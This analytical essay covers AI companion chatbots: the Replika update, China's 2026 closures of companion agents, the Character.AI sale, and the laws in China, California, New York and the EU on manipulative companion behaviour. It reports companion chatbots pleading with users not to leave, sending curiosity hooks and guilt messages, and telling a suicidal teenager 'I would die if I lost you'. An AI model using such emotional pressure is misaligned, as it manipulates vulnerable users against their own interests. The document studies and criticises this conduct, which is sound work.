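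Nobody appears to have directly tested whether explaining a companion's silence helps the user, though the experiment would be straightforward. Researchers could have people talk to a companion every day for a week, then randomly assign them to an ordinary reply, an unexplained silence, a silence with a notice about a fault, or a silence that the character blames on hurt feelings. They could ask participants how they feel an hour later and again the next day.

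### Replika in 2023

A companion can seem to withdraw while still answering every message. In February 2023, Replika's developer, Luka, removed erotic role-play from the app. Italy's data protection authority had shortly before ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data because of risks to children and vulnerable people. Companions that had engaged with sexual messages began to deflect them. Many users experienced this as rejection by a partner, and some said the companion they knew was gone. In March, the company restored the old version for users who had joined before February.

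*Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas et al., 2024) found that the update made users feel as if a different character now had their companion's name and face. Users who felt this more strongly were more likely to mourn the old companion and to value the new one less. In further experiments, users of AI companions reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn its loss more than the loss of various other products.

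This is good evidence that the grief was sincere and was for a particular character, since people who missed only a feature would have had less reason to mourn. It is weaker evidence of how many Replika users grieved, because people who post about an update are probably more upset than those who don't notice it, and people who expect to mourn may not do so.

Luka also had reason to change something. Replika's reviewers had complained for years about unwanted sexual advances, and a filter would have protected them. But the filter changed what the companion said. When a character who said "I love you" on Monday changes the subject on Tuesday, it seems to the user that the character's feelings have changed. A notice from Luka, outside the character's voice, could have told her that the company had made the decision. Letting adults choose would have been better still, because it would have served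 both the people who wanted romance and those who had asked their "brother" to stop flirting.

Smaller changes can have a similar effect. A technology executive quoted by 刘 and colleagues said that some companion companies had switched to a more capable model and then faced crowds of angry users who felt that the character was no longer the same person. *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology publication 爱范儿, points out that a company can change a character's model, memory or safety rules without telling the user. A saved chat can't show how the character would answer the next message.

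### How people interpret an ending

In the online communities that *"Death" of a Chatbot* examines, people often see the companion as separate from the company and software that run it. A user can therefore believe that her companion still loves her and that the platform is keeping them apart.

A user's experience depends partly on who she thinks caused the change and whether she thinks it can be undone. People who blame the platform for a change that looks reversible can get stuck in long attempts to repair it. They might rewrite the character's description, try old prompts and wait for the next update, but none of this brings the companion back or lets them grieve for it. Replika's partial reversal in March 2023 must have been a relief to many people, but it also gave users of other apps a reason to keep waiting.

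The paper draws on grief psychology and on self-determination theory, which holds that people need autonomy, competence and connection with others. It uses them to develop four design principles (closure, restoration, practice and relatedness) and gives sample designs for each. Closure means helping the user end the relationship. Practice and relatedness apply afterwards, when a user who has learned to talk about her feelings with a chatbot could use that skill with people.

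Restoration is harder to combine with closure, because an offer to bring a companion back gives users a reason not to say goodbye. The two are compatible only if the company makes clear which one it is offering. After a temporary fault, it should promise to restore the character and do so. When it is closing a service for good, even a vague hint that the character might return is unkind.

The paper's sample designs illustrate what a company could build, but they don't show that users would recover faster. The evidence about closure comes from what people chose to post, and those who left a companion by choice may have been less attached to begin with.

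### The closures in China

The largest known withdrawal of companions happened in China in the summer of 2026, when new national rules on humanlike AI were about to take effect on 15 July. Characters that users had created, known as agents, were removed from three big general-purpose chatbots. Tencent took down this part of its Yuanbao app on 30 June. It isn't clear how much warning the company gave.

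The other two services gave very little notice. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reports that ByteDance's Doubao told users on the night of Friday 3 July that agents would go offline 12 days later, on 15 July. The next morning, Alibaba's Qwen announced that it would disable humanlike and user-created agents on 10 July, six days later. Doubao's users could still read their old conversations until 15 October, but Qwen's users lost access to conversations and character settings at the shutdown.

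The rules explain why the companies acted, but not why they told users so late. The authorities issued the rules on 10 April, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*, 12 weeks before Doubao's notice. Some of the delay may have come from uncertainty, since Lv (2026), in *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features*, reports that officials hadn't yet published detailed standards. The companies may also have hoped to keep the feature. Even so, they could have told users in May that it was at risk. Closing it wasn't the only way to comply either, since dedicated companion apps stayed open. A ByteDance employee told the *Economic Observer* that closing the feature was the cheapest way for such a large app to avoid the risk.

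In its notice, Doubao gave "product function adjustments" as the reason. A grieving user cannot learn from this who took her companion away or whether it might come back.

The last thing users saw could make the loss feel personal. *发送“爷爷”后收到红色感叹号* (2026), from the Shanghai news outlet 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), tells the story of Luo Mengmeng, whose grandfather died of lung cancer in 2023. She had described his character and habits to Doubao and paid someone to copy his voice from old recordings. On the last day, she avoided talking to the agent out of dread. After midnight she typed "Grandpa". A red exclamation mark appeared, with a notice that the agent had been "set to private" and couldn't receive messages.

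On WeChat, China's main messaging app, people see a red exclamation mark when a contact has blocked or deleted them. Doubao may have reused a standard error message without anyone there considering how it would look beside a dead man's name. But it was the last thing many users would see, and the company had 12 days to write a kinder, accurate message, such as "ByteDance has closed this feature."

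Others lost their companions without saying goodbye. Li Linlin, 24, cried for days after losing an AI boyfriend with whom she had exchanged about 700,000 words over two years, according to Fu's *'I still miss him'* (2026). A 24-year-old called Li, possibly the same woman, told Sixth Tone (*China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners*, 2026) that she understood the business and legal reasons for the closure but objected to its bluntness, which she felt ignored what users had invested.

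Some people had used a companion because it couldn't reject them. The *Economic Observer* article describes a student about to start her last year of school, whose classmates had insulted her over a leg condition. She gave her companion a standing instruction: "You're not allowed to look down on me." Such an instruction controls how the character treats her, but the company can still withdraw the character.

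Nobody knows how many people grieved. The headline on Fu's article refers to millions, but neither ByteDance nor Alibaba has published how many people had a companion. ByteDance's last count, from 2024, was more than eight million agents, but many were presumably tutors, writing aids or characters that someone tried once, and some people made several. The interviews show how bad the loss could be for someone deeply attached, but not how common that was. Just Security notes that some parents of young children were relieved.

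### Lost histories and failed replacements

Doubao's three months of read-only access helped, but users could not download everything at once. They could take screenshots, or select messages and export the text. One of Sixth Tone's interviewees had exchanged more than 35,000 messages with a character based on her ex-boyfriend. If each screenshot held seven messages and took ten seconds, saving them all with screenshots would take about 14 hours.

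This can't be because the files are too large. Li Linlin's 700,000 words would fill only a few megabytes as plain text, about the size of one phone photo. ByteDance would have had to write an export tool and check that each file went to the right person, which is ordinary work for a company of its size.

ByteDance let people take some of a character's data to Maoxiang, but not the memory of past conversations. Many users valued their companion mainly for that memory. One woman quoted in *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void* (Zhang, 2026) said that AI remembered everything about her, down to her favourite food. A user can type a new character description in a minute, but would have to tell the new companion again about things such as her exams, her mother and an argument in March.

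The woman with 35,000 messages joined a group campaigning for users' rights, moved her data to Maoxiang and paid for another copy of her ex on a different platform. It never felt the same, and she said she would pay Doubao to reopen the feature. Her efforts closely resemble the repair cycle that *"Death" of a Chatbot* describes.

Her case also complicates the demand that all users be able to keep their companions. She had created the character because she couldn't speak to the real man, and by her own account the chats became an addiction that made her cling to the past. A perfect transfer would have restored those chats and moved recordings of his voice to another company, and nothing suggests that anyone asked his permission.

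Even so, a sudden closure is a poor way to treat addiction. She got no help and no say in the timing, and she went straight to a substitute. Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who researches AI companionship, told Sixth Tone that platforms should offer ways to mourn and ways to save memories and move characters. She added that people can recover only when others acknowledge their distress. This is too strong, since people do get over losses that nobody else takes seriously, but being laughed at for crying over an app is unlikely to help.

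### The sale of Character.AI

On 12 October 2026, Character.AI announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it had filed for bankruptcy and was looking for a buyer, and that it would wind the platform down if no suitable bid came. It continued to bill subscribers, so for about seven weeks people were paying for characters that might soon disappear. The company reminded them that they could export their data or delete their accounts.

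Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC has since won the auction for Character.ai's platform, brand and AI models with a bid of over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney won a separate licence to some of the technology, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. A court hearing is due on 7 and 8 December, and Character.ai expects to complete both deals around the end of the month. Another bidder is in reserve in case the main sale falls through.

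Adult users should be able to open the same accounts and find the same characters and chat histories, which is far better than what happened to Qwen's users. The characters will probably also sound much the same at first, because the new owner is getting the models as well as the conversations.

It doesn't guarantee that they will stay that way. The company has promised "high safety and privacy standards", but the announcement contains no commitment to keep the present models, prices or rules. 爱范儿 reports, citing Reuters, that Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month with about 12 million monthly users. An owner who takes on such losses will probably have to make changes. One obvious saving would be a cheaper model, which might make a user's companion seem dull or distant.

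The buyer is also almost unknown, and Dent (2026), in *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*, calls it a "mystery company". A user who doesn't want it to hold two years of her intimate conversations can delete her account, but then she loses the companion too. She can export the chats first, but the companion will no longer reply. Character.AI reasonably says that the buyer needs the data to keep accounts working. But users still have to choose between their privacy and the relationship while knowing very little about the new owner.

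The buyer won't receive the accounts or data of users under 18. There are good reasons not to give children's conversations to a new company, but for a 16-year-old who has spent months writing stories with a character, the sale amounts to a closure. The announcement doesn't give her a deadline for saving her stories.

### Punishment and explained limits

A company can also let its chatbot end a conversation because of what the user has done. In August 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to close a chat in its consumer apps. Claude is meant to do this only when a user stays abusive after several attempts to redirect the conversation, or when the user asks it to. Anthropic instructed it not to close a chat when someone might be about to harm themselves or another person. The user can't add messages to the closed chat, but can immediately start another, or edit an earlier message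 and continue from there.

Anthropic said the feature was mainly a precaution in case the welfare of AI systems matters, though it was highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status. Someone who thinks Claude has no welfare to protect can still find the limit reasonable, because it inconveniences abusive users very little and everyone else hardly at all.

Unexplained silence can pressure a user to appease a companion chatbot. Suppose Tom swears at his companion for ten minutes after a bad day at work, and it stops replying without explanation. He doesn't know whether it will be back in an hour or never, so he apologises repeatedly and perhaps buys it a virtual gift. If it replies after the gift, he learns that gifts end the silence. If the app instead closed the chat, told him that repeated abuse was the reason, and let him start again straight away or the next morning, he wouldn't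 need to appease the companion to get it back.

Some defenders of moody companions will find this too impersonal, because a friend who has been sworn at doesn't issue a notice with a time on it. A character could say "I'm not doing this tonight, talk to me tomorrow" without spoiling the fiction. That would be fine as long as she is there the next day whether or not Tom grovels, and the app enforces the limit only for abuse. If she said the same thing because he had mentioned a girlfriend, she would be punishing him for having one.

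A companion app would need to change Anthropic's version before copying it. Claude's users often have many separate chats, so they lose little when one closes. A companion app's user may have kept a single conversation going for a year, and closing it permanently could take away what she values. The app should instead pause the conversation and keep the history.

The exception for people in danger matters even more on a companion app. Someone who is frightened or suicidal may also be furious and abusive, and a rule that ends the conversation after a certain number of insults could cut her off when she needs help. The app could stop the role-play and still show her how to reach a crisis line or a person she trusts. It should not announce the change in the character's voice, so that a user who has just told her companion she wants to die doesn't have to read "I can't talk to you any more" from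 him.

### What a fair ending would need

A user can't reasonably expect a company to run a companion forever, but the company should tell her truthfully why it is shutting the companion down and give her enough time to prepare. The company should name the law if one requires the closure, or admit that the feature loses too much money if that is the reason. The message should come from the company, because a character who explains that he has to leave invites her to plead with him.

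How much time a company should give users depends on why the service is closing. Three months seems reasonable for an ordinary commercial decision. ByteDance kept an archive available for that long, which shows that a large company can do it, but users could only read the archive. A period in which the companion still answered would have helped them more. Some users would want a last conversation, while others, like Luo, would rather stay away, so the app shouldn't start a farewell unless the user asks for one. It certainly shouldn't use the closing date to sell a final month of premium chat.

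A company that discovers its companion chatbot is encouraging suicide has to act quickly, but it could stop the dangerous conversations the same day and still let users read their chat histories. Safety rarely justifies deleting those histories unless they themselves put someone at risk.

Users should also be able to download everything in one file, including the character's description and the notes it has saved about them. A user could then reread what she wrote during a hard year, or try to rebuild the character elsewhere if she thinks that would do her good, though the file itself won't bring the companion back. If the companion imitates a living person, the company has a reason to leave that person's voice out of the file unless he agrees.

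Companies need to build these tools before they get into financial trouble. A company that is losing millions of dollars a month and has just dismissed its engineers is unlikely to build a careful export system for customers it is about to lose. Companies could offer the download from a user's first day and set aside enough money to keep a read-only archive online for a few months after the app closes. This would cost little compared with running the models.

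## Who is responsible and what the law restricts

A companion chatbot's plea may come from the model's training text, tuning for engagement, the company's instructions, the character's creator, or the user's own prompting. The source matters because it affects who could have prevented the plea. Most of the new laws place duties on the company that offers the chatbot, regardless of the source.

### Where a plea comes from

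Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI character named after Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. When he wrote that he sometimes thought about killing himself, the character told him not to talk like that and added, "I would die if I lost you," according to a July 2025 bill analysis for the California Legislature.

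Any of the five sources could have contributed to that line. Television drama and fan fiction contain many such declarations. Users create Character.AI's characters, and Sewell was also playing a part, under the name Daenero. If the company tuned its model to hold people's attention, that would also have favoured intense replies. The transcript doesn't show which sources contributed, but tests could.

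| Possible source | Evidence that would show it | Who could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | The model pleads when it has only a name and a relationship to play, before any tuning for companionship | The model's developer, or an app company that picks another model or checks replies |
| Tuning for engagement | With the same instructions, pleas become more common after tuning on session length or return visits | The company that tuned the model |
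| The company's instructions | The instructions call for neediness, and the pleas stop when someone deletes those lines | The company that wrote them |
| A user-made character | Other characters on the same model plead much less | The character's creator, and the platform that hosts it |
| The user's own prompting | The chat log shows the user asking for neediness, and a new account with the same character gets none | The user, and the company once the user steps out of the story |

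Outsiders can compare characters and open new accounts. They can read a company's instructions to its chatbot only if they leak, as Ani's did, and they can't see how the company tuned its model.

Causes can also combine. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plain model pleads with users to stay in 5% of goodbyes. Tuning it for engagement raises this to 8%, giving it a needy character instead raises it to 10%, and doing both raises it to 30%. Of that 25-point rise, tuning alone explains three points and the character alone explains five. The other 17 appear only when the two are combined, so neither the company nor the character's creator can blame them entirely on the other. The company could have kept the rate at 10% by not tuning for engagement, and the creator could have kept it at 8% by writing a calmer character, so either could have prevented most of the pleas.

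The company still bears more of the responsibility than the user who creates a character, because it can count the chatbot's pleas across thousands of conversations and block them. A teenager who types "jealous vampire boyfriend" into a character form cannot know how often the character will beg.

### What an outside audit can show

The farewell audit by De Freitas and colleagues shows how six apps answered goodbyes, but not why. "Please don't leave" could come from a manager who wanted longer sessions or from a model imitating romance novels. Evidence of intent would be in the company's instructions, its comparisons of different farewells and its staff targets.

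A company's response to an audit is also evidence of its intent. If it learns that its app answers a third of goodbyes with pleas to stay and changes nothing, it has chosen to keep the pleas, whatever their origin. A second audit a year later could therefore reveal more about intent than the first, provided the company had seen the earlier results.

Flourish, the wellness app in the audit, gave no manipulative replies to 200 goodbyes. Its true rate under those conditions is probably below 1.5%, because an app with a 1.5% rate would do this only about 5% of the time (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This is good evidence that an app can politely let a new user leave, so other companies can't easily claim that language models make pleading unavoidable.

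It doesn't show that anyone at Flourish set out to prevent pleading, since the company may just have chosen a calmer character. It also doesn't show how the app responds to someone who has used it for six months, or what it sends her the next morning. Pleas might also be harder to remove from a romance app than from a wellness app.

### China's Interim Measures

China's Interim Measures on humanlike AI interaction, in force since 15 July 2026, protect adults as well as children. According to a full Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, they apply to services for the public in China that provide continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character, thinking and way of communicating. Customer service, work assistants, education and research tools are exempt if they don't involve such interaction, but a general chatbot with a companion feature is not exempt.

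Three of the provisions concern dependency. A company may not cater to users excessively, make them dependent or addicted, and damage their real relationships. It may not use psychological manipulation to lead them into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. It also may not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction. To enforce the rule on goals, a regulator would need evidence of intent. The rule on excessive catering seems to require proof of flattery, dependence and damaged relationships, and it would be hard to prove all three from chat logs alone.

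Companies must tell users that they are dealing with AI, and show a pop-up reminder to anyone who seems overly dependent. After every two hours of continuous use, they must also remind the user to watch the time. The Measures apply the two-hour reminder to everyone, although Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists it as a duty towards users who show signs of dependence.

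Companies may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use other humanlike services. Companies must also provide a mode for minors with time limits, and let parents block particular characters and limit spending. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors in which over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI and not with real people. That is worrying, though for some children the feeling may be temporary.

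The rule on exit is the most useful one against manipulative farewells. When a user asks to leave by closing a window, speaking, or typing a keyword, the company must stop the service promptly and must not obstruct the exit by continuing the conversation. A curiosity hook sent after such a request would seem to break this rule, whatever the company intended. It is less clear whether "I should get some sleep" counts as a request to leave.

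The fines are small for a large company. Where no other law sets a penalty, they reach 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) for serious violations and 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health. The authorities can also order a company to stop the service, which would worry ByteDance much more than a fine.

The legal scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the Measures for not making clear who is regulated. They propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers. This would help where one company supplies a model and another turns it into a girlfriend chatbot, because the supplier may never see the instructions that tell the chatbot to act jealous.

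### What California dropped, and what it added

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), usually called SB 243, became law in October 2025 and took effect in January 2026. A company must disclose that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. It must also have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users at risk to crisis services. If it knows a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is AI and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

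The July 2025 draft went further, requiring companies to take reasonable steps to stop companions from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more engagement, use or replies. This could have covered pleas to stay when users say goodbye and the "I miss you" messages that the July analysis described as a way to make inactive users feel guilty. The draft also required reminders for all users every three hours and independent audits with published summaries.

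Legislators had removed all of this by September. That month's analysis for the California Legislature (2025) lists the narrower notices and the loss of outside audits among the recent changes, but it doesn't mention the engagement clause. It still describes the bill as an attempt to address "emotional manipulation risks". The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, withdrew its support and warned that the weakened bill would give parents a false sense of protection, but it didn't mention the engagement clause in its four objections either.

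The clause's weakness was that any question encourages a reply, so a company couldn't easily have known whether "How was your day?" was allowed. But the Legislature could have narrowed it to cover only pressure on people who were leaving or had stopped replying.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on the same day he signed SB 243. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot that could foreseeably harm them in specified ways. According to DLA Piper (2025), Newsom feared the bill might in effect ban children from using conversational bots, and he promised to work on further legislation in 2026.

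California's SB 1119 became law on 10 September 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 1119*, 2026). It limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). OpenAI supported the law. An analyst quoted in LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* says that SB 1119 also bars emotionally manipulative behaviour towards children.

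SB 1119 also brings back independent audits, but the audit reports will stay confidential, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). The attorney general will publish an annual report on them from 2028. Parents may therefore still depend on university researchers to find out which apps send their children pleading messages.

### New York's two laws

New York's first companion chatbot law took effect in November 2025. Companies must tell users of any age that they aren't talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and every three hours. They must also have a procedure for users who mention suicide. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* lists this law and SB 243 among the first on companion chatbots.

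Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much stricter law on 28 October 2026 that takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists 12 features that companies may not provide to minors. A chatbot may not suggest that it is human or has human emotions, claim a personal relationship with the user, make emotional appeals, or flatter the user. It also may not bring up the user's emotions unprompted or encourage the user to keep their conversations secret. Most of these bans apply to what the chatbot writes, so the state doesn't have to prove where a line came from or what anyone intended.

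Another clause bars a companion chatbot from using information about a minor's health or personal matters that it learned more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. This would prevent a chatbot from using a teenager's old confidences to keep her attached. But if a girl says on Monday that she wants to die, the clause, read literally, would also stop the chatbot from taking this into account on Wednesday. The attorney general can issue regulations under the law and should address this case early.

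The state can seek up to $25,000 per violation, damages, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data. It can also ask a court to order the destruction of algorithms trained on that data, which could cost a company far more than the fines.

### The federal inquiry, state lawsuits and European rules

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. It ordered Alphabet, Character.AI's developer, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from engagement, develop and approve characters, and test for harm. Their answers could provide evidence about intent that an outside audit lacks. The inquiry is a study and sets no rules, and such studies can take years. The FTC began a similar one on social media in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

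States can also use general consumer law. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. Such a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents. It can also protect adults, whom most of the new state rules on conduct don't cover.

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025. The ban covers systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to seriously distort a person's decisions, if they cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability or social or economic situation in a similarly harmful way. A company doesn't have to intend the harm. The ban probably doesn't cover the most effective farewell tactic,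 because losing 80 seconds to "one more thing" is hardly significant harm. It more plausibly covers a companion that threatens suicide to stop a break-up.

Older EU consumer law may apply better to how chatbots handle farewells. It prohibits misleading and aggressive commercial practices, and under the European Commission's 2021 guidance, the decisions it protects include whether to keep using a service. The Digital Services Act bans manipulative interfaces on online platforms, but it is uncertain how far this ban applies to a private conversation with a chatbot.

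### Which behaviours the rules cover

The table compares four laws. New York's column describes the law for minors that takes effect in January 2027.

| Behaviour | China's Measures | California's SB 243 | New York's 2026 law | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Ban it if it is excessive, creates dependence and damages relationships | No rule | Bans it | Bans it only if manipulative and likely to cause significant harm |
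| Unprompted messages | No specific rule | No rule | Bans unprompted questions and content about the user's emotions | Same high threshold |
| Pressure at goodbye | Ban continuing the conversation to obstruct an exit | No rule | Bans emotional appeals, but probably not curiosity hooks | Same high threshold |
| Silent treatment | No specific rule | No rule | Bans some sulky messages, but not silence | Same high threshold |
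| Sudden closure | Require advance notice where possible | No rule | No rule | No rule |

SB 1119 may fill some of California's gaps for children, depending on how courts interpret emotional manipulation.

Legislators have paid the most attention to flattery and almost none to the silent treatment. Most of New York's list applies to what a chatbot generates, and a missing reply isn't an output. A companion that told a 15-year-old "I'm too hurt to talk to you" would break the law, but software that withheld replies for an hour after an insult probably wouldn't, unless the attorney general added this to the list by regulation. Few legislators seem to have considered the problem, perhaps because nobody has documented a major app withholding replies this way.

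The message "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" also fits New York's list poorly, since it doesn't claim feelings or flatter the user. China's rule on exit covers it better because that rule concerns what happens after a user asks to leave, whatever the emotional content of the reply.

None of the four laws gives users a general right to stop unprompted messages, and a company can comply with most of them while ignoring a user's request not to be texted at work. New York's ban on unprompted emotional content would cover "Are you feeling lonely?" but perhaps not "Guess what I found today!"

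China requires companies to give notice of closures but sets no minimum period, so Qwen's six days' notice in July would presumably have been enough. The Measures also require companies to let users copy their chat histories, but do not specify that users must be able to download everything at once. A 2019 EU directive requires companies to warn consumers reasonably far ahead of changes that make a digital service significantly worse. A proper warning before Replika's 2023 update might have helped its European users.

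### Telling users that it is an AI

In Tech Policy Press' programme about farewells, Laura Karpas says that most of the hundreds of recent state bills on chatbot safety rely on disclosure and regular reminders. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology objects that nearly all users already know they are talking to a chatbot. De Freitas suggests that regulators define which tactics are acceptable when consumers can't perceive them. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) criticises British policy for focusing on AI as a technical system and neglecting how people experience it, for example as a confidant or partner.

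The experimental evidence mostly supports Luria. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, telling people that advice came from an AI didn't significantly weaken its effect on them. Players who knew that a computer was excluding them still felt hurt. SB 243 requires a notice that the companion is an AI for adults only if it would otherwise mislead a reasonable person, so an app whose users all know it is an AI may never have to show adults one.

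The July analysis of SB 243 describes a Belgian man who came to believe that a chatbot called Eliza was a real person, and who later took his own life after it encouraged his suicidal thoughts. A notice that the chatbot was not human might have helped him early on, but it is hard to believe that one would have been enough by the end. Disclosure makes sense as a minimum because it is easy to provide, and young children may need it more than adults do.

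Reminders triggered by two or three hours of continuous use will miss many heavy users. According to the same analysis, the average user spends around two hours a day on Character.AI. Someone who spread that time over six 20-minute sessions would never see a reminder. A limit on total daily use would reach her, but it would be much more intrusive.

Companies could instead tell users things they don't already know, such as that a timer triggered a message or that the model behind a companion has changed. But a chatbot's pleas can work even on people who know they are talking to a chatbot, so disclosure can't replace rules about pressuring users.

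### Adult choice, speech and vague standards

Adults may reasonably want a companion that flatters them or says it missed them. New York's 2026 law is meant to protect minors, but it also affects adults, because a company may offer the banned features only after it has checked that the user isn't a known minor. The user's own statement of her age isn't enough. The company must offer more than one way of checking, including at least one that doesn't need government identification or that keeps the user anonymous, and must then delete the data. An adult who still doesn't want to prove her age will lose access to features such as a chatbot's declarations of love.

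Industry groups object to the wording. The trade association CCIA (2026) wrote in June that companies couldn't tell in advance whether their products would comply, and that a ban on encouraging users to self-isolate might catch ordinary public health advice. It also argued that teenagers might move to foreign services beyond the reach of US law. The Business Council of New York State complained in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier draft covered homework tools and coding assistants.

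The final law exempts customer service and technical tools, but only if they can't discuss anything else. It also bans flattery altogether, whereas the draft that CCIA quoted applied only to chatbots that put flattery ahead of the user's safety. If a chatbot tells a 16-year-old that the second verse of her poem is lovely, the company can't be sure whether it has broken the law. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, quoted by Levy, asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". That is a fair objection, and a company might respond by making its chatbot uselessly bland for everyone under 18.

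In the United States, rules about what a chatbot may say could also conflict with constitutional protection of free speech. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025, the federal judge hearing the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death declined to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech at that early stage.

Rules that enforce a user's own decision should be easier to defend on all three grounds. Requiring a companion to stop when a user says goodbye gives her what she asked for, while a ban on flattering adults would take away something that many of them want. There is a loose precedent in a 1970 US Supreme Court decision, which upheld a law that let householders order a company to stop mailing them advertisements they considered sexually provocative.

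Such a rule could also be precise. It could allow the companion one reply after a user says she is leaving, with no question, plea or hint of something she will miss. Testers outside the company could check this as De Freitas and colleagues did, and the company would know in advance what to build. The rule would also forbid a friendly "Doing anything nice tonight?", but that seems a small loss.

A rule limiting how chatbots respond to goodbyes would need an exception for a user whose goodbye suggests that she may be about to harm herself. China's Measures require a company to stop promptly when a user asks to leave and to intervene when her life appears to be in danger. They do not specify which duty comes first, but intervention should.
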